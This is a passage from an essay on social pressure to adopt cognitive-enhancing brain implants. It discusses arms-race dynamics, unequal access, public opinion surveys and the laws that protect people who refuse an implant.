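Some augmentations do more than change who wins. Being six inches taller would bring little benefit if everyone else grew too, but a better memory would still be useful if everyone had one. If the implant also gave its owner 4 points of benefit without taking anything from others, Anna and Ben would each get 6 if both augmented. That is more than the 5 they started with, so the arms race would no longer make them worse off, but Anna would still get nothing if she alone refused. Douglas mentions that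 enhanced workers might also help everyone else by lowering prices and speeding up research. Those gains would reduce the loss for people who declined, but would not restore their position relative to others.

Schooling shows how a useful enhancement can become compulsory. Douglas notes that governments made primary school compulsory partly because they believed it made workers more productive, and that a government might treat an effective enhancement the same way. A critic writing for Oxford University Press (2021) argues that transhumanists who compare cognitive enhancement to public health measures are already moving towards legal mandates, and attributes to Nick Bostrom the view that pressure through insurance and education could make way for such mandates. That view is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's insistence that adults should decide for themselves. Most people are glad that school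 is compulsory, since reading is valuable even when everyone can do it. But an implant could leave people dependent on its maker, whereas they keep what they learned at school after they leave.

Many car parks, banks and concert halls now assume that every adult owns a smartphone. No law requires one and nobody meant to punish people without one, but their lives have become harder. In 2023 an experiment by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, with more than a thousand American college students, gave direct evidence that people can feel trapped in this way by social media. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to give up the app for four weeks if other students kept it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. Students who disliked the app still didn't leave on their own, even though deleting an app is much easier than removing an implant.

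### Who could afford it

Anna and Ben could at least both buy the implant. If only Anna had the money, she would win every time, and her higher salary would help her buy the next model. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 73% of Americans surveyed said that brain chips would increase inequality because only the wealthy could get them at first.

Augmentation could sometimes make competition fairer. Douglas gives the example of Jane, a student who can't afford the latest textbook but can get a drug that improves her thinking. If she takes it, she harms her classmates' chances, but they had an unfair advantage to begin with. However, poorer people are seldom the first to get new medical technology.

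Making augmentation free for everyone would solve only part of this. *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*, which discusses Chile's legislation, argues that fair access would dispel the fear of an enhanced elite exploiting everyone else. Free augmentation would help Ben if money were his only problem. If he didn't want an implant, it would make his position worse, because more of his rivals would have one and people would be less sympathetic when he fell behind. A government that wants to protect both the poor and the unwilling therefore has to do more than pay for the surgery.

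Children would have even less choice. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's programme to build superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can make them more intelligent. If many parents at a school did this, the others would have to either accept an operation they disliked for their child or see the child struggle to keep up.

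### What people say they would do

Surveys suggest that most people would refuse a brain implant today. The newest results are about noninvasive devices. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* describes a survey of 500 American consumers that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published on 3 November 2026. In it, 39% were interested in brain sensing without surgery for sleep, focus or mood, and 29% would use devices controlled by thought. The firm expects such devices to become a consumer market, so it has an interest in finding enthusiasm, but even its figures are well below half.

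In July 2024 the polling company YouGov found that 20% of respondents across 17 countries and territories would consider having a computer chip in their brain (Simeon 2024, *Computer chip technology*). The figure was 11% in both the United States and Britain but 38% in India. Men were more willing than women (25% against 15%). If these differences lasted, augmentation might divide countries as well as neighbours, and governments might worry about countries whose citizens were more willing than their own.

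In a larger American survey, Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), 78% of adults said they would not want a chip meant specifically to improve thinking, and 20% said they would. Fortune (2022) reports that the survey sampled 10,260 people and that 59% would find the chip more acceptable if they could turn its effects off. In July 2016, Pew Research Center (2016) reported that 32% of more than 4,700 American adults would want an implant that greatly improved their concentration and ability to process information, while 66% would not. Willingness may have fallen between the two surveys, but the questions differed.

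People may also know too little about implants to predict what they would do. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* describes an online survey in which only 30% of 1,142 respondents were already familiar with brain-computer interfaces.

More importantly, respondents to these surveys are saying what they would want while almost nobody has an implant. Anna might truthfully say that she didn't want one and still get one a month after Ben did. Many respondents seem to realise this, since a majority in Pew's 2022 survey expected people to feel pressure to get a chip. The surveys are good evidence that people don't want this future, but we can't reliably infer from them that people would refuse implants once others had them.

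### What the law protects

Governments have started to regulate brain technology, though mostly to protect its users. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law protect brain activity and the information it yields. In 2023 the country's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. Someone who refused an implant could use the same provision to resist a government that tried to impose one, but it would be much less help against an employer who preferred augmented staff.

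UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to make sure people give free and informed consent. It also advises against using the technology on children except for medical treatment, and warns against using it to monitor workers' productivity. These last two points come closest to addressing the pressure on people to use the technology, since much of that pressure is likely to come from parents and employers. But the recommendation is not binding. *Cognitive liberty*, an encyclopedia article on the proposed right to control one's own mind, notes that no international human rights treaty recognises it as a distinct right.

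American states have concentrated on data. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. Montana and Connecticut passed their own laws in 2025, and Connecticut's took effect in July 2026. These laws limit what companies may do with information from a customer's nervous system. They do almost nothing for people without devices, who give companies no such information.

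Some older laws protect refusal more directly. Wisconsin made it illegal in 2006 to require anyone to have a microchip implanted, and California did the same soon afterwards. Legislators were thinking of identification tags under the skin, and courts might have to decide whether the laws also cover devices in the brain. Even if the laws did cover them, employers would not need to require implants if applicants who had them kept doing better at interviews.

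Protecting people from that competition would take a different sort of rule. A 2008 US law forbids employers to use genetic information in hiring, and a similar law could stop them from asking about implants, but they could still hire whoever worked fastest. Sports authorities ban performance-enhancing drugs altogether, which frees Anna and Ben from the trap as long as the tests work. A ban suits a race, where the point is to see what the runners can do, but few patients would want to ban a surgeon's implant if it made operations safer.

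Governments could more easily protect people's ability to live without an implant. Several American states and cities require shops to accept cash, so that people without a bank card can still buy food. Similar laws could require banks, hospitals and courts to remain usable by unaugmented people. These laws would also be a practical answer to Wikler, because they would stop augmented people from making ordinary adults incompetent by redesigning everything around themselves. But they would slow those institutions down, and unaugmented people would need enough political power to make everyone else accept the delay.
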